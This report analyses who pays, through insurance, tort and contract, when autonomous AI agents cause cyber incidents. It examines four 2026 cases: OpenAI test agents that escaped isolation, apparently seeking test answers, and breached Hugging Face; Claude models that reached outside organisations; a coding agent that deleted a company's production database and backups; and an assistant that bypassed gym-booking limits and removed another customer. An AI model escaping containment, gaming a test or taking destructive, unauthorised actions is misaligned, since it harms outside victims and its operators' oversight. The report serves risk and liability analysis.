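# Who Pays When an Autonomous AI Agent Causes a Cyber Incident: Insurance and Liability Among Labs, Deployers and Hosts

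## How cyber losses are paid for

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions on computer systems with little or no human approval of each step. An agent needs access to files, passwords and networks to do useful work, but with that access it can also break into another company's systems or delete its own user's data. An agent cyber incident is unauthorised access, data loss or disruption of computer systems caused by an agent's own actions, with no human directing the harm. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside companies, with no reported damage, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

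Insurance policies, liability law and commercial contracts determine who bears the cost of a cyber incident. All three developed around human intruders and ordinary software faults, and most of their terms come from those cases.

### The parties

The lab develops the AI model. The deployer puts an agent to work and gives it tools, credentials and tasks. The host supplies infrastructure. It may be a cloud provider whose servers run the agent, a repository that stores the model, or the supplier of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. An outside victim is a harmed party with no contract with the lab, deployer or host about the agent.

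Insurers charge these companies a premium and promise to pay certain losses in return. Reinsurers insure the insurers. As Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026) explains, they take on part of the large or unpredictable losses, so a primary insurer can sell more cover than it could safely carry alone.

One company often holds several of these roles. A lab that tests its own agent is also the deployer, and a cloud company that trains models and rents out servers is both lab and host. An insurer can also be a reinsurer. Jürgen Reinhart, Munich Re's chief cyber underwriter, put the company's 2025 cyber premiums at $1.7 billion, half from primary insurance and half from reinsurance, in Munich Re's July 2026 interview *Cyber Insurance*.

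An AI agent cannot owe anyone money. No jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons, and the law attributes their actions to their owners, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. The owner can be hard to identify, however, because the lab owns the model, the deployer configures the agent and the host owns the machines.

### How a policy is built

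A cyber policy is a long contract with a fairly standard layout. Chubb's *Cyber ERM Version 2.2 policy wording* (2022), a 30-page British form, opens with a schedule that names the policyholder, the dates and the sums. Endorsements and insuring agreements follow, then about ten pages of definitions, four of exclusions and seven of conditions.

The insuring agreement is the insurer's basic promise. Hiscox's *Cyber Coverage Part* (2019) covers loss that results from a data breach, a security failure or an extortion threat, provided the policyholder discovers the event during the policy period. These three events are called triggers, and the insurer owes nothing unless one of them happens. The policy's definitions determine what counts as a trigger such as a security failure, so coverage for incidents caused by AI agents depends heavily on their wording.

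Two numbers bound the payment. The retention is the first slice of each loss, which the policyholder bears. Under At-Bay's *Cyber Insurance Policy Form* (2023) the insurer is liable only for the part of a loss above the retention, and the retention itself "remains uninsured under this Policy". The limit is the most the insurer will pay. Leaving other terms aside, the payment works out as

payment = the smaller of (loss − retention) and the limit,

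and it is zero if the loss is below the retention. Take a retention of $50,000 and a limit of $1 million. On a loss of $300,000 the insurer pays $250,000. On a loss of $1.5 million it pays $1 million, and the policyholder is left with half a million.

Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus Policy* (2026) sets separate limits for different kinds of loss, with one maximum for the whole policy. It also applies a waiting period to business interruption, so the insurer pays nothing for a short outage. Retentions spare insurers small claims, and they are also meant to reduce moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists deductibles, which work in much the same way, among insurers' tools against moral hazard.

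An exclusion removes a kind of loss that the insuring agreement would otherwise cover. War is a familiar example, and some insurers now exclude AI. An endorsement amends the standard form and can widen or narrow the cover. Taft's *Policyholder Files Suit for Cyber Attack* describes *Conesys v. Palomar*, a lawsuit over an endorsement. After a hacker halted its business, Conesys paid a ransom with its insurer's knowledge and alleged millions of dollars in further damage. The insurer applied an endorsement that set a lower limit for extortion threats, and Conesys sued, arguing that the endorsement was not part of the policy.

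### First-party and third-party cover

First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, and third-party cover pays what the policyholder owes to others. In *Cyber Insurance*, the US Federal Trade Commission tells small businesses that first-party cover includes forensic investigation, legal advice on who must be notified, the notices themselves, data recovery, lost income and extortion. Third-party cover includes payments to affected consumers, settlements and judgments, and the cost of lawsuits and regulatory inquiries. First-party claims make up 62% of the cyber claims that Munich Re actively manages.

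The same loss can be first-party under one policy and third-party under another. Suppose a deployer's agent breaks into an unrelated company's network. The company's forensic bill is a first-party loss under its own policy. If the company sues the deployer for that bill, it becomes a third-party claim under the deployer's policy.

Cyber insurance is also only one line among several that may respond:

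- Cyber policies cover non-physical damage from malicious and non-malicious events, usually both the policyholder's own costs and its liability to others.
- Technology errors-and-omissions policies (tech E&O) cover a technology company when customers claim that its product or service failed and cost them money.
- General liability policies cover claims for bodily injury and property damage. A cyber event usually involves neither, as Chubb's *Cyber Risk Management Guide* (2024) warns.
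- Directors-and-officers policies (D&O) cover claims over how a company's leaders ran it. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court held that such insurers must cover a $28 million settlement between Harman International and its stockholders, a case that McGuireWoods' *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms D&O Coverage in Harman International Bump-Up Exclusion Dispute* (2026) summarises.
- Crime policies cover theft of money by fraud, such as a forged payment instruction. Some cyber forms, Tokio Marine HCC's among them, include a version of this cover.

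Chubb expects a single AI incident often to set off several of these policies at once, with disputes over which of them should respond.

### One breach, from the bill to the lawsuit

Blackbaud, an American company, hosts donor records for schools and charities. Travelers (2025), which insured 78 of those clients, alleged in a court brief that a hacker entered Blackbaud's systems on 7 February 2020 and went unnoticed until May. The hacker copied files on more than 13,000 customers, about a quarter of the total, and Blackbaud paid a ransom of 24 bitcoin. In July, Blackbaud told clients on its website that they did not need to do anything. In September, it conceded that the hacker might have accessed bank details and social security numbers.

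Blackbaud had sent its clients a "toolkit" of next steps. The clients hired forensic firms to work out what data was at stake, lawyers to work out which notification laws applied, and printers to send the notices. They also bought credit monitoring for donors. These costs were all first-party losses, and the clients claimed them from their own insurers.

Travelers paid $1,558,086.39, and some of its policyholders paid another $550,000 in deductibles, roughly a quarter of the combined total (Chief Justice Seitz, 2026, *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc.*). Together with the other insurers in the case, Travelers paid more than $2.1 million across 97 clients (Gross, 2026, *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*). That averages about $22,000 per client, which is probably too little to justify a charity suing a software company.

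Insurers can do so instead, by subrogation. According to *What Is Subrogation*, by the insurance reference publisher IRMI, an insurer that has paid a loss takes over the policyholder's right to recover from whoever is legally liable. This right may come from the policy or from general principles of fairness (equitable subrogation). Either way, the insurer generally gets no better claim than the policyholder had. If the client's contract caps what it could recover from Blackbaud, the cap can bind the insurer too.

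The insurers sued Blackbaud for breach of contract and negligence. Blackbaud had promised every client, in identical contracts, to maintain commercially reasonable security and to make reasonable efforts to limit the harm from any breach. The insurers alleged that it had kept unencrypted data on obsolete servers without security patches. A lower court dismissed the case, partly because the insurers had pleaded all the clients' claims together. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed on 13 February 2026. Seitz wrote that the clients' claims involved the same contract terms, the same alleged breaches and similar costs, and that the details of each client's response could wait for the evidence-gathering stage.

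The ruling decides very little about who finally pays. It allows the complaint to proceed, but only in contract, because the insurers did not appeal the dismissal of their negligence claims. Six years after the break-in, no court has found that Blackbaud broke its promises, and the liability caps are still to be argued. If the insurers win, the policies or state law will determine how much goes back to the clients for their deductibles. Regulators have so far cost Blackbaud far more than the insurers have. Gross lists $3 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, $49.5 million to states and the District of Columbia, and $6.75 million to California. If the threat of paying makes hosting companies more careful, subrogation was probably a smaller part of that threat here than regulation.

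Other insurers are doing the same. Bloomberg Government's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025) reports that a Chubb subsidiary paid more than $500,000 on a staffing company's ransomware claim and then sued the company's data and security suppliers. The subsidiary alleged that one supplier never set up multi-factor authentication, a second login check, although its contract required it.

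Recovering a loss is harder when the victim has no contract with the party at fault. Claims Journal (2026) describes such a case, *Axis v. Barracuda*. Zoll Medical bought email services from Fusion, which used archiving technology from Barracuda Networks. A breach at Barracuda exposed health information about Zoll's customers, and Zoll settled their class action. Zoll had a contract with Fusion but not with Barracuda. Axis, Fusion's insurer, took over the claims against Barracuda. For Zoll's share, it sought equitable indemnification, a remedy based on fairness rather than breach of contract. A company hacked by a stranger's AI agent is in much the same position as Zoll.

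### Negligence, strict liability and indemnity

Without a contract, a victim must usually rely on tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* describes two basic standards.

Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to meet a standard of care. The victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* gives careless behaviour as the straightforward example of a breach. After an incident involving an AI agent, the victim might argue that the deployer carelessly gave the agent an administrator's password for a task that did not need one.

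Under strict liability, whoever causes an injury pays for it, even if they were careful. The best-known example in the United States is products liability, where the victim must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts have given is that a business can often bear the loss or insure against it more easily than the victim can.

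Indemnity is a duty to cover someone else's loss. It usually comes from a contract. For example, a software supplier may promise to pay whatever its customer owes third parties because of the software. Courts sometimes impose indemnity without a contract, which is what Axis was asking for. Indemnity is easily confused with subrogation because in both cases one company pays and another reimburses it. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Subrogation Allowed Despite Indemnification* explains that an insurer claiming subrogation enforces someone else's rights, while a company claiming indemnity enforces its own.

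### The size of the market

Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) estimates that global cyber insurance premiums were nearly $15 billion in 2025 and should reach about $28 billion by 2030. Reinhart's figure for 2026 is nearly $16 billion. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* gives a similar figure for 2026, $16.4 billion, but forecasts only $17.1 billion for 2027 and puts annual growth since 2022 at a steady 5%. At that pace, premiums would reach about $20 billion in 2030. Munich Re's forecast requires growth of around 15% a year from 2026, though Munich Re acknowledges on its survey page that growth has slowed over the past three years.

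The cyber insurance market is small on either forecast. Munich Re estimates that cyber makes up less than 1% of non-life premiums in the United States, and most cyber risk is uninsured. Many victims of an AI agent would have no policy to claim on and could recover their losses only through liability law or contracts.

### What changes when an agent does the damage

Claims Journal and Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* both use the example of a company that gives an agent access to its network to find and repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through connected systems and exposes customer data. The company would face bills like those of Blackbaud's clients, for forensics, lawyers, notices and credit monitoring. Whether anyone else pays them depends on three questions.

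A policy that requires an outside attacker or a security failure may not cover an incident caused by an agent that used the access it was given. The agent had valid credentials and permission to be on the network, so there may have been no "unauthorised access", at least at the start. The lack of malicious intent does not in itself rule out cover. Munich Re counts one non-malicious loss event for every three malicious ones, and both kinds are typically insurable.

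The company could try to hold the lab legally responsible for the model's behaviour, or the host for a weak sandbox. Outsiders could bring claims against the company itself if their data was exposed. Each claim must be based on a contract or a tort, and a contract may cap the amount that can be recovered.

Morgan Lewis advises companies to compare their insurance requirements and indemnities with each party's actual control over credentials, system configuration, monitoring and incident response. The company that could have prevented an incident may not be the one that pays for it. For example, the deployer might be able to revoke the agent's password, but the lab, the host or an outside party's insurer might pay for the loss. The deployer would then have less reason to monitor the agent.

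## Four agent incidents and who bore their costs

Four incidents from 2026 show who pays when an agent does damage. Two arose in AI labs' own security tests, one at a small software company, and one when an Australian man tried to book gym classes. Most of the facts come from the companies and people involved, and hardly any of the costs have been published.

### OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems

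In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which stores AI models and datasets for much of the industry. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility and wrote that the agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

OpenAI was both lab and deployer. It had trained the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, set their task, and run the test environment. Hugging Face is normally a host, but in this incident it was an outside victim because it had nothing to do with the test.

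JFrog and Modal Labs had smaller parts. JFrog makes Artifactory, a package-storage program that OpenAI ran inside the test environment. The agents reached the internet through it, according to Fortune (2026). Modal rents out computing power for AI work. One of its customers had left an application open to anyone online, and the agents used it as a base, so part of the attack ran on machines that Modal had rented out for another purpose. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform, and Hugging Face corrected its account to say the same.

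OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. Cameron stresses in *The five-day gap* that it did so deliberately, to measure the models' full capabilities. The isolation of the test environment was then the main barrier between the agents and other people's computers, and it failed. Cameron, who writes for law firms, argues that nobody governed the boundary as a whole, because OpenAI controlled the environment, JFrog supplied the package software, and Hugging Face looked after its own servers. That seems right, but OpenAI was best placed to prevent the attack because only it knew that the test was running and could have called it off.

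It also had warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give the main dates:

- Late May: an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet in tests where they were not supposed to have it.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents. Staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.
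- 5 July: after an outage in the package software, OpenAI opened a security incident. It made repairs and restarted the tests.
- 9 July: the agents got into the Modal customer's application.
- 10 to 13 July: they got into Hugging Face's systems and spread through them.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. It did not know whose.
- 19 July: an alert about OpenAI's own systems prompted an investigation.
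- 20 July: OpenAI connected its findings with the break-in at Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and went to the FBI before it knew who was responsible. Cameron dates the detection to 16 July, but Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion by then, so it had probably noticed the agents earlier. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack, apparently unaware of its own role. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote again to ask for help cancelling Hugging Face credentials that its investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same.

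The labs' test escapes left Hugging Face with cleanup costs, so early coverage that described no reported damage was right only in a narrow sense. Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and had to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions by the agents. Commercial AI models blocked its requests for help because their safety features could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open Chinese model on its own servers instead. These are first-party losses, like those of Blackbaud's clients. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a total.

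OpenAI's spending is easier to estimate. By early August it had used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips to investigate, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). Infrastructure experts valued that at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, and Forlini suggests about $7 million. OpenAI may have moved the computing from its research budget, in which case it gave up research time instead of spending extra money. It also hired the security firm CrowdStrike, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI calls the cost of these steps significant but gives no figure.

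Nearly all of this went into OpenAI's own systems and models. OpenAI offered Hugging Face help with the forensic work and a place in a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its cyber-capable models.

On 25 July, after meeting OpenAI executives, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked the company for full records of what the agents had done and $100 million of computing power, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. The computing power was for building cyber defences, not for covering Hugging Face's losses, and the sum is about fourteen times Forlini's estimate for OpenAI's investigation. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that OpenAI had committed to neither request by late July. The article argues that what OpenAI owes depends on the cause. If the agents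 escaped through their own ingenuity, the whole industry needs new defences, but if an engineer misconfigured the test environment, OpenAI owes "an apology rather than a fund". The cause matters less for Hugging Face's own costs, since it had to rebuild its servers either way.

State officials acted before any claimant did. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states asked OpenAI to preserve documents in eleven categories, including anything about earlier intrusions by its agents. They also told it to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena under consumer protection law on 24 August. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a US Senate subcommittee sent questions to OpenAI's chief executive in September. These actions don't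 reimburse Hugging Face, but they create legal work for OpenAI and could end in penalties, as similar actions did for Blackbaud.

One lawsuit has followed. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It seeks no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". There appears to have been no ruling or settlement.

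OpenAI's two accounts do not mention an insurance claim. Companies rarely announce claims, so one may still exist.

### Claude models in three organisations' systems

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check its own security tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the incidents on 30 July.

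Anthropic was the lab and the deployer. Irregular, a company that builds security tests, supplied the environment and so acted as host. After a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had a live internet connection that neither knew about, although Claude had been told in its instructions that there was none. Anthropic says it is making repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It was describing its approach to fixing the problem, not promising to pay anyone.

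Anthropic has not named the three victims. Claude took credentials from one of them and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another was a security company. Code from that incident ran on 15 outside systems in all, so Claude may have affected more owners than the three Anthropic counts.

The earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its report.

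A wider search turned up a fourth case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January, but Anthropic discovered this only in August. Anthropic says it has now notified everyone affected. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and The Next Web concludes that the problem lies more in the supply chain for evaluations than in the models. But Anthropic could also have checked the connection, and it had chosen to run the models without the safeguards it adds to released products. It now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without those safeguards.

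Anthropic's July report gives no costs for Anthropic or the victims, and mentions no compensation or insurance. It says Anthropic is working with the two organisations on repairs. Unless the parties have made private arrangements, the victims are presumably paying for their own staff and investigators.

### The deletion of PocketOS's databases

In the third case, the victim was the company using the agent, PocketOS, which sells software to car-rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent working on a task in PocketOS's test environment deleted the company's production database, which held the live data its customers relied on, along with the backups. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and threw the business into chaos for 30 hours.

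PocketOS was the deployer, and Railway, a cloud provider, hosted its data. The agent was a product of the software company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor does not fit neatly into the role of lab, deployer or host, because it built the product through which PocketOS used the model but neither developed this model nor deployed the agent.

PocketOS had left the agent an access key with far more power than the task needed, and Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately, without asking for confirmation. The founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in a post copied on Readwise that PocketOS would never have stored the key if it had known what the key could do. He told Railway's chief executive about the deletion within ten minutes. At that point, the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

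Railway then restored the data. It had kept separate disaster backups, according to *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a forum post by Railway user docrocket-mad that cites the company's account. Railway also changed its system so that every deletion now waits 48 hours before becoming final. Tom's Hardware read Railway's statement as an admission of some fault.

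Railway therefore paid for the recovery, while PocketOS and the rental companies bore the disruption. None of them has published a figure for its costs, and there is no sign that Cursor or Anthropic contributed. Railway repaired the damage and improved containment without a court order, but it had commercial reasons to do so because Crane's post had drawn more than 6.8 million views. Other customers may not get the same treatment. The forum user, who had accidentally deleted a production database, was asking Railway to escalate the case and look for the same kind of backup.

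### The gym booking

The fourth case is the smallest and the least certain. An Australian man, whom reports call Andrew, asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. The assistant allegedly got around the booking system's limits and reserved classes months ahead. When he asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, it removed another customer and could not undo the change.

Most of the story comes from what Andrew told the Australian broadcaster ABC News. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, commented the day after ABC's report and relied on it for the facts.

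Andrew was the deployer. *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that he used OpenClaw, a platform for personal agents, running on Anthropic's Claude. OpenClaw usually runs on the user's own computer, so he may also have been the host. The booking system had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

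Andrew seems to have learned what happened from the agent, since Information Age quotes what looks like the agent's report to him. It is unclear whether anyone told the gym or the other customer. The known loss is one place on a waiting list, far too little for a lawsuit or an insurance claim. But Andrew, the deployer, was a private person with no security staff, and an agent with access to something more valuable than a gym timetable could have left him owing far more.

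### The delay between harm and attribution

PocketOS knew within minutes what had happened and which agent had done it. Hugging Face learned whose agents were responsible about ten days after the first intrusion, and for part of that time it was paying for forensic work without knowing whether it faced criminals, a foreign government or a company running a test. The victim of the earliest incident that Anthropic disclosed in July waited roughly three months, and the delay in the January case was more than six months.

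Delay adds to the victim's costs. Cameron points out that a company must decide whether to notify clients, insurers and the police when someone else may have the facts it needs to decide. Delay can also affect cover where a policy requires discovery during the policy period, because a victim that learns of a break-in half a year later may by then have a different policy.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had detected nothing, so without its notice they would have had nobody to pursue. This gives labs an incentive not to search their records thoroughly, because a search can find people to whom they may owe money and who might otherwise never contact them. Searching is also expensive; Anthropic's wider review flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer inspection. The Next Web notes that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it.

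Both labs disclosed what they found, so the incentive is not decisive. But OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's admission, so both disclosures followed from Hugging Face detecting a single intrusion. Other victims may not yet know that they were breached. The complaint against OpenAI lists further intrusions that came to light after July, including a May intrusion into RubyGems, a software repository, and others into Australian government websites.

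Constantin cites a CNBC report that the suit against OpenAI appeared to be the first public case of its kind. If so, nobody had publicly sued a lab over the other three incidents by the end of September.

| | Hugging Face | Irregular tests | PocketOS | Gym booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Deployer | OpenAI | Anthropic | PocketOS | A private user |
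| Host | OpenAI; Modal's servers ran part of the attack | Irregular | Railway | Unclear, perhaps the user |
| Other supplier | JFrog (package software) | None named | Cursor (coding agent) | OpenClaw (agent platform) |
| Who suffered harm | Hugging Face, Modal's customer and users of other services | Three unnamed organisations; a further case from January | PocketOS and its car-rental customers | Allegedly the gym and another customer |
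| Main safeguard that failed | Isolation of OpenAI's test environment | Internet restrictions in the test environment | Limits on the agent's access key and on deletions | Checks in the booking system |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face | Anthropic | PocketOS | The user |
| When the victim learned the source | 20 July, about ten days after the first intrusion | From 27 July, up to about three months later | Almost at once | Unknown |
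| Known costs | Hugging Face's clean-up (no figure); OpenAI's investigation ($4–15 million in computing) | No figures | 30 hours of disruption; recovery by Railway (no figures) | One place on a waiting list |
| Lawsuit | One, by a non-profit, with no claim for damages | None known | None known | None known |

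## When an agent's action counts as an insured cyber event

No insurance claim from the four incidents appears to be public, but standard policy forms are, and comparing them with the facts gives a fair idea of which losses insurers would cover. Coverage depends heavily on who is claiming. An outside victim claiming its own loss has the strongest case, a deployer whose agent damaged its own systems has a less certain one, and a lab or deployer facing someone else's lawsuit has the weakest.

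### The triggers in published policies

Cyber policies combine some or all of these triggers:

- **Security failure**, or security breach. Beazley (2021) defines it as "a failure of computer security to prevent" certain events, including unauthorised access and infection by malicious code.
- **Unauthorised access or use.** Tokio Marine HCC treats this as a security breach in itself, whether or not any security measure failed. It must affect an "Insured Computer System", which broadly means the policyholder's own.
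- **Data breach**, or privacy breach. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement* (2026), a form for law firms, covers the "theft, loss, or Unauthorized Disclosure" of personal or confidential information. Nobody has to break in.
- **System failure.** Beazley's definition is "an unintentional and unplanned interruption of computer systems". This covers outages that no attacker caused.
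- **Dependent business interruption.** This pays for income that the policyholder loses when a supplier's systems go down. Beazley requires a written contract with the supplier.

These forms have no separate trigger for a rogue employee. An employee who uses a work password to steal data may instead trigger the cover for unauthorised use, and the misconduct exclusions mostly do not remove an innocent employer's cover. For example, the exclusion in a policy that Coalition (2026) arranged for an English town council applies only to dishonest or malicious acts that a senior executive committed or knew about.

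System failure matters most for AI agents, but the Oregon form pays for lost income and data recovery only after a security breach. The other three forms also pay after a system failure. Small customers can buy this wider cover. The town council paid £177 before tax for a policy that included system failure cover and had a £250,000 limit.

### An outside victim claiming its own loss

Hugging Face's loss looks like an ordinary intrusion. *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents stole credentials and moved through Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face had not authorized their access, so the incident meets both Beazley's and Tokio Marine HCC's definitions of a security breach, neither of which requires a human intruder or a motive.

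Lawyers at the firm Clyde & Co were less sure. Their commentary *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), published three days after OpenAI came forward, raises the question of whether insurers will treat such an intrusion as a traditional cyber event. It says that nobody stole data, demanded a ransom or encrypted any systems, but the agents did download private code. Even if they hadn't, unauthorised access would be enough to start a claim under these forms.

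Even with a valid trigger, Hugging Face would not recover all its costs. Tokio Marine HCC pays for outside forensic specialists and lawyers. It also pays for advice on preventing another breach if it consents beforehand. The Oregon form excludes internal salaries, so a victim with that wording would have to pay for its own engineers' time.

The organisations that Claude broke into could rely on the same trigger, although two of them had not noticed the intrusions. Tokio Marine HCC requires an executive to discover the event during the policy period and report it within 60 days. A victim that first heard from Anthropic on 27 July would therefore claim on the policy in force that day, even if the intrusion happened in April, and would have until 25 September to report it.

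Modal's customer is a harder case because it had left its application open to anyone online. Under Beazley's wording, the insurer could argue that no security failed because the application had none. That argument doesn't apply under Tokio Marine HCC's wording, which requires only unauthorised use, and the customer had presumably never agreed to let strangers launch attacks from its application.

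### A deployer whose own agent did the damage

A cyber policy may not be triggered when a company's own agent deletes records with valid credentials, because there is no attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) calls this "the PocketOS problem", after an incident that involved no intruder, and warns that cover becomes less likely as companies give their agents more autonomy.

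That is a fair reading of a form like Oregon's, but it leaves out system failure. PocketOS's disruption was unplanned and unwanted, and it lasted about 30 hours, well beyond the eight-hour waiting period that the town council's policy applies to most outages. PocketOS would still face two problems with the wording.

Coverage depends partly on where the data was. Beazley's system-failure cover applies to computers that the policyholder operates and either owns or leases, and it excludes interruptions of anyone else's computers. PocketOS kept its database with Railway and could argue that it leased and operated its share of Railway's cloud. If that argument failed, it would need dependent cover, which applies to suppliers' systems and varies between insurers. Beazley covers any unintended and unplanned interruption of a supplier's systems, while Tokio Marine HCC requires a more specific cause,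 such as unauthorised access or an operational mistake by the supplier. Railway's system had carried out a valid command, so under Tokio Marine HCC's policy PocketOS would have to show that accepting the command without confirmation was itself a mistake.

The order of events is also a problem. Tokio Marine HCC pays to recover data when a system failure destroyed it, but at PocketOS the deletion came first and caused the outage. An insurer could therefore refuse the recovery costs while accepting the claim for lost income. PocketOS could reply that the mistaken deletion was the system failure. Railway restored the data, so lost income was probably the larger part of the loss.

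PocketOS might also have a claim for a privacy breach. Tokio Marine HCC's definition includes "the inability to access or failure to provide Private Information", and PocketOS held its customers' business records. The privacy breach cover would pay for lawyers, forensic work and notices, but not for lost income.

These differences affect a deployer's incentive to be careful. A company with system-failure cover can recover most of its losses from a long outage even if it left a powerful access key within the agent's reach, so it has less reason to restrict the key than a company that would bear the whole loss itself.

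OpenAI was also in PocketOS's position, because its agents moved through several of OpenAI's own systems before they reached the internet. OpenAI had not authorised this, so a security breach is easier to show. Recovering the investigation costs may be harder. Tokio Marine HCC's cover for breach investigations pays the fees of outside experts, which might include CrowdStrike's, but it does not mention the policyholder's own computing, which OpenAI used heavily in its investigation.

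### Authorised credentials and authorised acts

An agent with a valid password can still do something nobody allowed. That counts as unauthorised use if "unauthorised" describes the act, but not if it describes the credential.

The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's definition covers both access by an unauthorised person and "the use of Computer Systems in an unauthorized manner". Tokio Marine HCC refers to "unauthorised access" and "unauthorised use" without defining either, so both readings are possible. Courts often interpret unclear insurance terms against the insurer that wrote them, which would help the policyholder.

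In Morgan Lewis' example, an agent hired to repair security flaws exploits one it was supposed to fix. The agent's access would be authorised at the start under a test based on credentials, but exploiting the flaw would be unauthorised under a test based on acts. The same reasoning applies to PocketOS, whose agent broke its safety rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and to the gym booking, where the user had an account but no right to remove another customer.

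The Oregon wording also requires that computer security failed to prevent the unauthorised use. An insurer could say that the password check worked as designed. The company could answer that permissions are part of security, and that permissions broad enough to allow the damage were a failure. The company's answer seems better, but it requires the company to prove that its own controls were poor.

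Coverage is easier to establish if the repair agent exposed data. The Oregon form covers a disclosure that the firm did not authorise and that its partners, senior lawyers and risk managers did not know about, regardless of the agent's credentials. The insurer would pay for forensic work, legal advice and notices to the people affected, but it would still cover lost income only if there was a security breach.

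Morgan Lewis distinguishes an agent that causes a conventional incident, such as a data breach, from one that makes a poor decision within its authority. An agent that orders far too much stock costs its owner money without breaching or interrupting any system. Such a loss may fall under professional liability cover, or it may be uninsured.

### A lab or deployer that someone else sues

Insurers usually write third-party cover for a policyholder that is hacked, with other people suffering as a result. Blackbaud is the typical case. But when a lab's agent breaks into a stranger's network, the breach happens on the stranger's computers rather than the lab's.

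Tokio Marine HCC covers claims that the policyholder failed to prevent a security breach, but the breach must be of an insured computer system, and Hugging Face's servers did not belong to OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that its agents first breached OpenAI's own systems and that this breach led to the damage at Hugging Face. Anthropic would find this argument harder to make because its test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so its agents did not have to break out.

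Both labs might instead rely on cover for failing to stop malicious code from passing from their systems to someone else's. This could fit the Claude incident in which code ran on 15 outside systems, but it fits less well where an agent logged in with stolen credentials. Technology errors-and-omissions cover is another possibility, but insurers designed it mainly for complaints by customers, and neither Hugging Face nor Anthropic's victims were complaining about a product they had bought.

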